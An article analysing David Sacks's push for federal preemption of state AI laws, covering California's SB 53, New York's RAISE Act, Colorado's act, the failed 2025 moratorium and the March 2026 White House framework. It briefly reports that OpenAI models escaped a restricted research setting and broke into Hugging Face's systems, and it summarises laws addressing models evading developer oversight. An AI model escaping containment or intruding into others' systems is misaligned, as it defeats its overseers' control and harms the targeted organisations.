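# David Sacks and federal preemption of state AI laws

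## Background: preemption, the state laws at issue, and Sacks's position in government

David Sacks is an American technology investor who served as the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto from January 2025 to March 2026. He has been a leading advocate of federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, to replace individual states' AI laws with one national rule. In Congress, supporters of preemption first sought a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (the 2025 moratorium), which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025 (the December 2025 order), which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that preempts them.

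### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's law conflicts. Preemption is common. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, lists drugs, banking, air transportation, securities, automobile safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape.

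Federal law can preempt expressly or by implication. Express preemption needs explicit words in a federal statute or regulation. A clause forbidding states to regulate how companies train AI models would be an example. Implied preemption has no such clause, and a court infers from the structure and purpose of the federal law that Congress meant to displace state rules. This can happen in two ways:

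- **Field preemption.** Federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves states no room to add anything. The Supreme Court has found this for nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive equipment.
- **Conflict preemption.** Either a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. If a federal statute required AI developers to keep certain incident reports secret and a state required them to publish the same reports, the first kind of conflict would arise. If Congress had deliberately set an upper limit on testing duties and a state went beyond it, a court could find the second.

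In all these cases the Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone". It has sometimes also applied a presumption that federal law does not override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. But Adkins and colleagues show that this presumption is unreliable. The Court has ignored it in a string of cases, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply where the statute has an express preemption clause. Lower courts have since disagreed about this. The exact wording of an AI preemption bill therefore matters a great deal to both its drafters and its opponents.

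Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. It can set a ceiling that state requirements may not exceed, or a floor that displaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in place (floor preemption). A savings clause can shield whole categories of state law, such as generally applicable laws, which cover everyone and do not single out AI. Fraud statutes are one example.

A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law, but according to the legal commentary *Supremacy Clause*, only where Congress has expressly or implicitly given the agency that power. A presidential order is an instruction to executive branch officials. It has no force against a state's law unless it draws on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. Because Congress did not enact it, a court could not find Congress's purpose in it. The president can tell the Justice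 Department to sue a state, but a judge would have to agree with the suit. The president can also ask an agency to write a rule, though the agency needs authority from a statute, or send Congress a draft bill, which Congress would have to pass.

There is no comprehensive federal AI statute on which to base preemption of state laws. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reviewed the 2026 state legislative sessions, judged preemption unlikely in the near term, and advised companies to plan for 50 different regulatory frameworks.

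### The state laws in dispute

Three state laws come up most often. California's and New York's cover the few companies that build the most powerful models. Colorado's would have covered far more businesses, because it applied to AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A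 frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and carries most of the duties.

A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological,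 radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not require government approval before a model's release or set a level of acceptable risk. The company decides what to commit to in its framework, and the state can penalize it for breaking those commitments. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees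 who work on these risks have whistleblower protection.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The state may also designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply with California's reporting rule by meeting the federal one. The act overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, imposing on California's local governments the kind of uniformity that Sacks wants Congress to impose on the states.

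**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, eight days after the December 2025 order, on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

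The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes over California's definitions almost word for word, including both thresholds and the meaning of catastrophic risk. The ban on risky releases is gone. These are the main differences that remain:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
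| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Ordinary incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and share the office's costs |
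| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A company could probably satisfy both states with one framework, though it would have to meet New York's shorter deadline. The laws may diverge later, because New York's new office can write whatever rules it needs to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, while California's law gives its agency no such broad power. Davis Wright Tremaine considers both statutes possible "prime targets" for a federal challenge under the December 2025 order.

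**Colorado.** Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, addresses a different subject, which it calls algorithmic discrimination. *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defines this as any use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected characteristic. Because the definition includes impact, it applies even to systems that nobody designed to discriminate. The act covers "high-risk" systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about Colorado residents in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

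Both the developer of such a system and the business using it (the "deployer") would have owed consumers reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers had to give deployers the documentation needed to assess the system. Deployers had to run a risk management program, complete impact assessments and tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them. Someone who received an unfavorable decision, such as an applicant refused a loan, could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A company that followed these steps gained a legal presumption that it had used reasonable care.

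Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of the paperwork if they met further conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act, so individuals could not sue under it.

These duties never took effect. The act originally set them to begin on February 1, 2026, and the legislature later moved the date to June 30. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, reported that Governor Jared Polis signed a less demanding replacement on May 14, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. So as of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws whose obligations are in force.

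### How many AI bills and laws the states have produced

People in this debate cite both the number of state AI bills introduced and the much smaller number enacted. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a company that tracks state legislation for clients, counts 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, or about 12 percent.

The number of AI bills introduced in state legislatures has risen fast. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) counts fewer than 200 in 2023, more than 600 in 2024, and 1,561 in 45 states by March 2026, with sessions still under way. The total depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill. The National Conference of State Legislatures had recorded only a little over 800 by March 20, 2026, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). MultiState's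 definition is broad because its clients want bills tracked under different views of AI, and it combines them.

States enacted slightly fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, even though legislators introduced many more bills. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 109 AI laws enacted in 2026 by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The center counts laws on data centers separately, and its 2025 total differs from MultiState's because the two use different methods.

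Neither figure measures the burden on companies, because a narrow rule about one type of chatbot counts as much as SB 53. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by Engine, an advocacy group for startups, describes states moving from broad frameworks toward narrower rules for specific products and uses.

### Sacks's offices

Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace network Yammer, and in 2017 co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, where he is a general partner. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on technology and politics that gives him an audience few White House advisers have had. In June 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco.

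Trump named Sacks "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. His formal title was special adviser for AI and crypto, a new position that he held from January 20, 2025 to March 26, 2026. He served as a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may work up to 130 days in a year and keep private employment. The post needed no Senate confirmation, and critics saw a conflict of interest in his continuing investments. On January 23, 2025, he also became co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He remained co-chair after leaving the adviser post.

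Both posts are advisory. As special adviser, Sacks could recommend policy to the president, help shape orders and proposals, and argue for them with legislators and the public. The council advises the president on science and technology. Neither post gave him the power to issue a regulation, sue a state, withhold a federal grant or vote on a bill. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations (the March 2026 framework) that include preempting state AI laws. Sacks left the adviser's post six days later.

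## Sacks's case for one national rule, and the replies

Sacks has made his case on his podcast, in interviews, and in a post on X titled "One Rulebook for AI" on December 8, 2025, three days before Trump signed the December 2025 order. Some of his arguments are about who should write AI rules. Others are objections to particular rules and would apply just as much if Congress wrote those rules.

### Interstate commerce

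Sacks began his December 8 post with jurisdiction. He argued that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over a national network. According to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog that quoted the post at length, he called this "clearly interstate commerce", of a kind that the Framers meant to reserve for the federal government.

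Congress very probably can pass a national AI law on this basis. But the Constitution does not generally stop states from regulating products that cross their borders, and states do so for cars, food and chemicals. The argument therefore supports passing a federal law more than it supports stopping the states before one exists. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large investor in AI, tries to justify limiting state laws before then. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the court doctrine that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Whether judges would strike down state AI laws on that ground is unsettled. In an interview on December 16, published as The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025), Sacks said that the order "is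 not the preemption itself" and that "we will ultimately need a law from Congress".

Sacks made a better version of the argument in the same interview. He argued that almost all the major AI companies are in California and must follow its laws, so those laws become "de facto" rules for everyone else. Texans and Floridians then live under laws written by legislators they didn't vote for. California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already defended the states' role in a statement on the December 2025 order. He argued that states have written safety rules for decades and called this work "a core pillar of state law" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

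Republican-led states had a different objection. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis worried that his state would lose the power to protect its citizens and their speech. Sacks answered that only Trump could protect red states from California. But a national rule would stay in force after Trump left office, and MRC Free Speech America noted a fear that a later Democratic administration could use it against those states.

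### Fifty sets of rules and the burden on startups

In the autumn of 2025, Sacks told his podcast audience that SB 53 was not bad by itself but that the trouble would come when every state had its own version, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He said the European Union had at least tried to create one authority: "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one." In the Hewitt interview in December, he instead called SB 53 "burdensome in and of itself" and predicted that companies would send reports with different definitions to 50 regulators on 50 deadlines. He said large companies would cope but startups would get "tangled up". He called the result "very expensive" but gave no figure.

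The main problem with this argument is the size thresholds in the laws. Most of SB 53's duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that New York copied. A smaller company has duties only if it trains a frontier model itself, which very few startups do. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties as a frontier developer under either law.

Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025) reports that Sacks, in the December 8 post, cited more than 1,200 state bills and over 100 enacted measures, and warned of "50 different AI models for 50 different states". Most of those bills failed, and many of the laws that passed concern narrow uses of AI. The states do not have 50 different regimes for frontier models, and the two main frontier laws share their central definitions.

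Sacks's case is stronger against Colorado's 2024 act, which covered ordinary businesses and only partly exempted small ones. A small software company selling a hiring tool in several states could have faced several such laws, each requiring its own assessments. Colorado replaced the act before its duties took effect, so nobody has measured what it would have cost.

Other advocates of a federal standard worry more about future state laws. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, warned a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development. Adam Thierer, testifying at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads", pointed to the 1990s, when Congress kept the internet free of state-by-state licensing and the United States went on to lead the industry. That comparison is evidence for an early federal choice of light regulation, but it is weaker evidence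 about disclosure laws like SB 53, which don't require licenses.

### The race with China

In June 2026, Sacks estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in AI and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. The title of an article by Bove (2026), *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, indicates that he had already blamed public pessimism in January.

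Sacks told Hewitt that even a small lead matters because the advantage in technology markets goes to whoever has the largest ecosystem, meaning the most developers and applications on its platform. If developers around the world settle on Chinese chips and models, he argued, they will be hard to win back, and Chinese values will spread with the technology.

This is a reason to care about delay, but it does not show that state laws cause any. SB 53 had been in force for five months when Sacks gave his estimate. The delay he has described most concretely would come from a federal AI regulator. In August 2026 he attacked that idea as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". None of the three state laws in the main dispute makes a developer wait for approval. New York's original ban on risky releases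 came closest, but the legislature removed it.

Sacks also said that China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labeling and on identifying AI-generated content. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the real risk was filling Chinese data centers with American chips, and that a single state law for the largest companies was minor by comparison. Sacks defends selling China older Nvidia chips, arguing that the sales take revenue from its national champion, Huawei, and keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. Neither man has estimated by how many weeks or months a state disclosure law might shorten the US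 lead.

### Ideology in model outputs

Sacks has directed this argument mainly at Colorado, whose rules on algorithmic discrimination also covered unintended unequal impact. He said on his podcast that developers could comply only by building "a new DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) into their models to stop any output that might have such an impact. In his December 8 post, he also named California and Illinois, and wrote that "this type of ideological meddling is how we ended up with 'black George Washington'". He was referring to Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate images of famous figures in early 2024.

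The example does not fit, because Google made those design choices itself and withdrew the feature in February 2024, before Colorado's governor signed the act that May. The act covered consequential decisions, such as those on loans and job applications, and set no rules for how a chatbot should describe or draw the American founders. SB 53 has no rules on political or social content.

Sacks's argument still reflects a real concern. A lender's model can apply neutral criteria and still reject one group more often, and the lender might respond by adjusting scores by group. People who think the law should punish only intentional discrimination will object to that, whether or not AI is involved. Congress would have to take a side in this civil rights dispute if it passed a federal AI statute. Sacks wants models to "strive for the truth and be ideologically unbiased", but a federal body that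 enforced such a standard would also be judging what models may output.

### Regulatory capture and the dispute with Anthropic

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of this in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*,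 2025).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported SB 53's revenue threshold to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. Startups were among its most important customers, he said, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He also said that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed the 2025 moratorium because that would have blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative", and it backed SB 53 because Congress was moving too slowly. Anthropic and Sacks therefore agreed that one national standard would be better, but disagreed about what it should contain and whether states should act in the meantime.

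The charge is hard to sustain for SB 53 because its thresholds put most of the burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors. In March 2026 Sacks made a different argument. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in Washington, in which companies would need permission to release models or to sell advanced chips abroad. He allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but still called this regulatory capture because it would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

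The argument about licensing is stronger, because a licensing process has fixed costs and takes time, and an established company can bear both more easily. A revenue threshold does not help a well-funded newcomer for long, and a regulator can lower it later. Kahn accepts that big firms find compliance easier. But he points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labor rules, and argues that the public is better off with those rules.

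The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". That difference matters more than anyone's motives, because wide distribution multiplies the danger if a single badly controlled model could cause a catastrophe, while an approval regime makes things worse if the greater danger is a few companies and the government controlling the technology.

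### The December 8 post and the "four Cs"

By December 2025, critics were calling preemption an amnesty for AI companies. Sacks denied that it was an "AI amnesty" or an "AI moratorium" and called it "a question of jurisdiction". He then addressed four concerns common among Republicans: child safety, communities, creators and censorship.

| Concern | What Sacks said | What the assurance rests on |
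|---|---|---|
| Child safety | States could still enforce laws that protect children online, such as those against child sexual abuse material | Generally applicable state law |
| Communities | Preemption would not force a town to accept a data center | Leaving local infrastructure outside preemption |
| Creators | Copyright is already federal, and courts will decide how it applies to AI | Existing federal law |
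| Censorship | Red states cannot stop blue states from pushing bias into models, but Washington can | A future federal rule |

Only the child safety promise rests on generally applicable law, and this weakens it. A ban on child sexual abuse material would survive because it covers everyone, but a law that singles out AI might not, such as one requiring a companion chatbot app to respond to a teenager's suicidal messages in a particular way. The March 2026 framework kept the same limit. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework's promise to spare states' "own generally applicable laws protecting children".

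An exception may not protect even the laws it names, as the legal research group LawAI found in a late draft of the 2025 moratorium. The draft listed laws on child sexual abuse material and on recording artists as examples of generally applicable law, but it exempted them only if they imposed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have litigated over that condition for years.

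The assurance to creators is also incomplete because copyright protects a song or a recording, while a singer's claim to her own voice usually comes from state law. The best-known example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists against AI imitations of their voices. Federal copyright would not protect that law from preemption.

Some conservatives wanted more than Sacks offered. Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, replaced "censorship" in Sacks's list with "conservatives" and said that tech companies wanting preemption "have to deal with those issues", according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the 2025 moratorium, later proposed her own single rulebook. Her *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill that would give companies a duty of care toward children.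 Sacks's post had promised to leave some state protections alone, but it proposed no new federal duty to replace the state protections that would be overridden.

### The case for leaving states free to act

Preemption without a federal standard would leave a gap in regulation, because states are the main source of AI-specific rules. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn says California's frontier law has made this less true, though it is still true at the federal level. Preempting that law would undo much of the change.

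Supporters of state laws come from both parties. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that Democrats and Republicans share an interest in protecting consumers from large technology companies, and warns against letting the issue become partisan. It quotes Blackburn, who said of the moratorium that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Another, practical argument for federalism is that states can try different rules, and a mistake in one state is easier to correct than one in a federal statute. Colorado's legislature, for example, delayed its act and then replaced it within two years.

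This case is somewhat weaker if Congress passes a serious standard of its own. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), a consensus had formed by March 2026 against preemption without a national framework. People who agreed on that could still disagree about what the framework should require, or whether states could go beyond it.

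Polling suggests that the public wants rules for AI, but it is less clear who people think should write them. Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 US adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy foundation. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and 9 percent chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The question did not mention states, so someone who wants a strict federal law could have given the same answer as someone who wants to keep SB 53.

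### Sacks's investments

On November 30, 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Sacks's financial disclosures showed 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in AI-linked companies that his policies could help. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House had given Sacks two ethics waivers in 2025, one for crypto and one for AI, reasoning that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings and that the rest were too small to compromise his work.

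Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that public service had cost him money. The waivers made his participation lawful, but he still had an interest in many companies that could gain from fewer state rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, suggested in 2026 that investors like Sacks may want to protect their AI holdings. Sacks's investments in startups are a reason to check his claims about them carefully, but they don't show whether those claims are true.

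### Product liability instead of approval

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could hold safety talks. Sacks told the companies to go ahead without one. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him telling them to stop pretending antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He argued that market pressure and product liability, which lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker, would discipline them. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* also quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

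Sacks went further in a Bloomberg interview on September 14, summarized in Chinese by 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that developers should be liable for unsafe models, and he rejected any exemption from liability. He was open to some transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. This brings him closer to SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and describe their use of outside evaluators, and his remaining objection on transparency is mainly that California wrote the rule.

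His view of the danger had changed less. In December 2025 he told Hewitt that AI chatbots were "really like a better web search". *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he told CBS News in September 2026 that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". Between those remarks, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted research setting and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks.

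Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agreed that developers should be liable but rejected the idea that this makes regulation unnecessary. Aviation has both liability and regulation. He had told the Senate in 2023 that lawsuits can take a decade and that it is often unclear which existing laws apply to AI. Liability also deters poorly when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Khan herself did not see lawsuits as enough. In October 2026 she called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The European Union combines the two approaches. It has the AI Act, and from December 9, 2026 its product liability rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured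 person need not prove the maker was careless.

A broad ban on state regulation of AI could also block the lawsuits that Sacks relies on, because American product liability is mostly state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute barring certain state "requirements" for medical devices also barred injured patients' claims under state common law. The March 2026 framework would itself limit some claims against developers.

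Congress could avoid this with a savings clause for tort law, under which injured people sue. Courts in 50 states would then decide, case by case, how careful an AI developer must be, so developers would still face much of the variation that Sacks wants to end. A federal right to sue would be more uniform. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, raised that idea at the 2023 hearing where Marcus testified, but it too would need an act of Congress.

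## The attempts to preempt state laws through Congress

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, where Republicans have held 53 seats since January 2025. Supporters of preemption first tried to get around this by using a budget bill in the summer of 2025 and the annual defense bill that autumn. In 2026 they turned to separate legislation, for which they would have to offer Democrats something in return.

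### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a critical report for the liberal Center for American Progress, traces how the text changed. The House version applied to any state or local law, existing or new, that "limit[ed]," "restrict[ed]" or "regulate[d]" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal laws, generally applicable laws and laws that "facilitate" AI. For example, a state could have kept a law that relaxed its rules for companies testing AI products, but not one that required those companies to publish the results. Private companies and the federal government could have sued to enforce the ban.

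The Senate took up the measure as part of a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass by simple majority but whose provisions must concern spending or revenue. Because a plain ban on state laws concerns neither, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, connected it to BEAD, the federal program that pays states to extend broadband. His first version mentioned BEAD only briefly and would have bound every state. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions fit the rules, raised concerns, Cruz revised the ban so that only states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

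It was unclear how much money a state would lose by refusing. Alvarez argued that the revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, made a similar argument. Cruz's version also dropped the exception for criminal laws. Alvarez said this could have blocked laws such as a Utah statute that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

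Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the other White House technology adviser, supported the moratorium. It was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

At the end of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, one of four Republican senators who had openly opposed the provision from the start. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the new text cut the ban to five years and made clear that only the $500 million depended on compliance. It exempted state laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, image or likeness. But those laws were still subject to the "undue or disproportionate burden" test and had to "reasonably effectuate" their broader purposes.

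Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a floor speech quoted in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews), she listed bills on privacy and digital replicas that Congress had failed to pass and said, "you know who has passed it? It is our states." She and Cantwell then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

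### What the 99-1 vote measured

This vote, which opponents of preemption often cite, overstates how many senators opposed preemption itself. Cruz voted to remove his own provision and urged the Senate to do the same, blaming "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, also rejects the claim that almost every senator was against blocking state AI laws. She attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the difficulty of making the ban fit the reconciliation rules. In September 2025, Cruz published a new legislative framework that again included preemption.

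Four Republicans voting with all 47 Democrats were enough to remove the provision. Once Blackburn had returned to the opposition, senators who still liked the moratorium could do little to save it, and would have had to defend a vote for it to governors and parents' groups at home. It matters more that Cruz had not secured a majority in a Senate with 53 Republicans, even after he halved the moratorium's term and added exceptions. The House might not have accepted the provision either. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members who said they would not support the final bill if it included the moratorium.

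### The defense bill

Supporters tried again in November 2025 with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). They wanted to preempt some state laws, particularly in California, where Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 seven weeks earlier, and New York, where the RAISE Act was waiting for Governor Hochul's decision. Trump publicly backed the idea on November 18.

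A defense bill is hard to vote against, but it still needs 60 votes in the Senate. Preemption therefore now required Democratic support as well as the Republican votes that Cruz had failed to hold. Supporters of preemption had no agreed federal standard to offer in exchange. Congress passed the defense bill in December without preemption, but with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump signed the December 2025 order while Congress was finishing the bill.

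### The March 2026 framework

The order also told White House officials, including Sacks, to draft recommendations for a federal law. The White House released them on March 20, 2026. They ask Congress to preempt three kinds of state law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) sets out:

1. laws that regulate "AI development";
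2. laws that "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it;
3. laws that penalize developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

States would keep their zoning powers, their rules for the AI systems they buy, and their "traditional police powers", including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the first clause fairly clear, apart from disputes about what counts as development, but the other two much less clear. Because a bank may lawfully reject a loan application without using AI, the second clause might preempt a state law on automated lending decisions, depending on what "unduly" means. The third clause conflicts with the exception for consumer protection, which traditionally includes product liability. A carmaker whose brakes failed only above the speed limit could hardly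 defend itself by saying that speeding is illegal, but a developer whose model lacked basic safeguards against criminal use might escape liability with a similar argument.

The framework contains no bill text. It opposes creating a new federal body to make AI rules and would leave oversight to existing agencies in each sector. The Foundation for American Innovation, which generally welcomed the framework, noted that it lacks transparency or testing duties for frontier developers and protections for whistleblowers, although California and New York already had such rules. In those areas, as with the moratorium, Congress would have overridden state law without setting federal rules.

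On March 26, his last day as special adviser, Sacks predicted that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months. He said there were "a lot of Democrats who would like to see a single, national framework", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the chance of early adoption "remote", because the framework left many conflicts unresolved and 2026 was an election year. Congress did not adopt it early. Some Democrats did negotiate, as Sacks had expected, but they wanted a federal regulator.

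### Blackburn's bill

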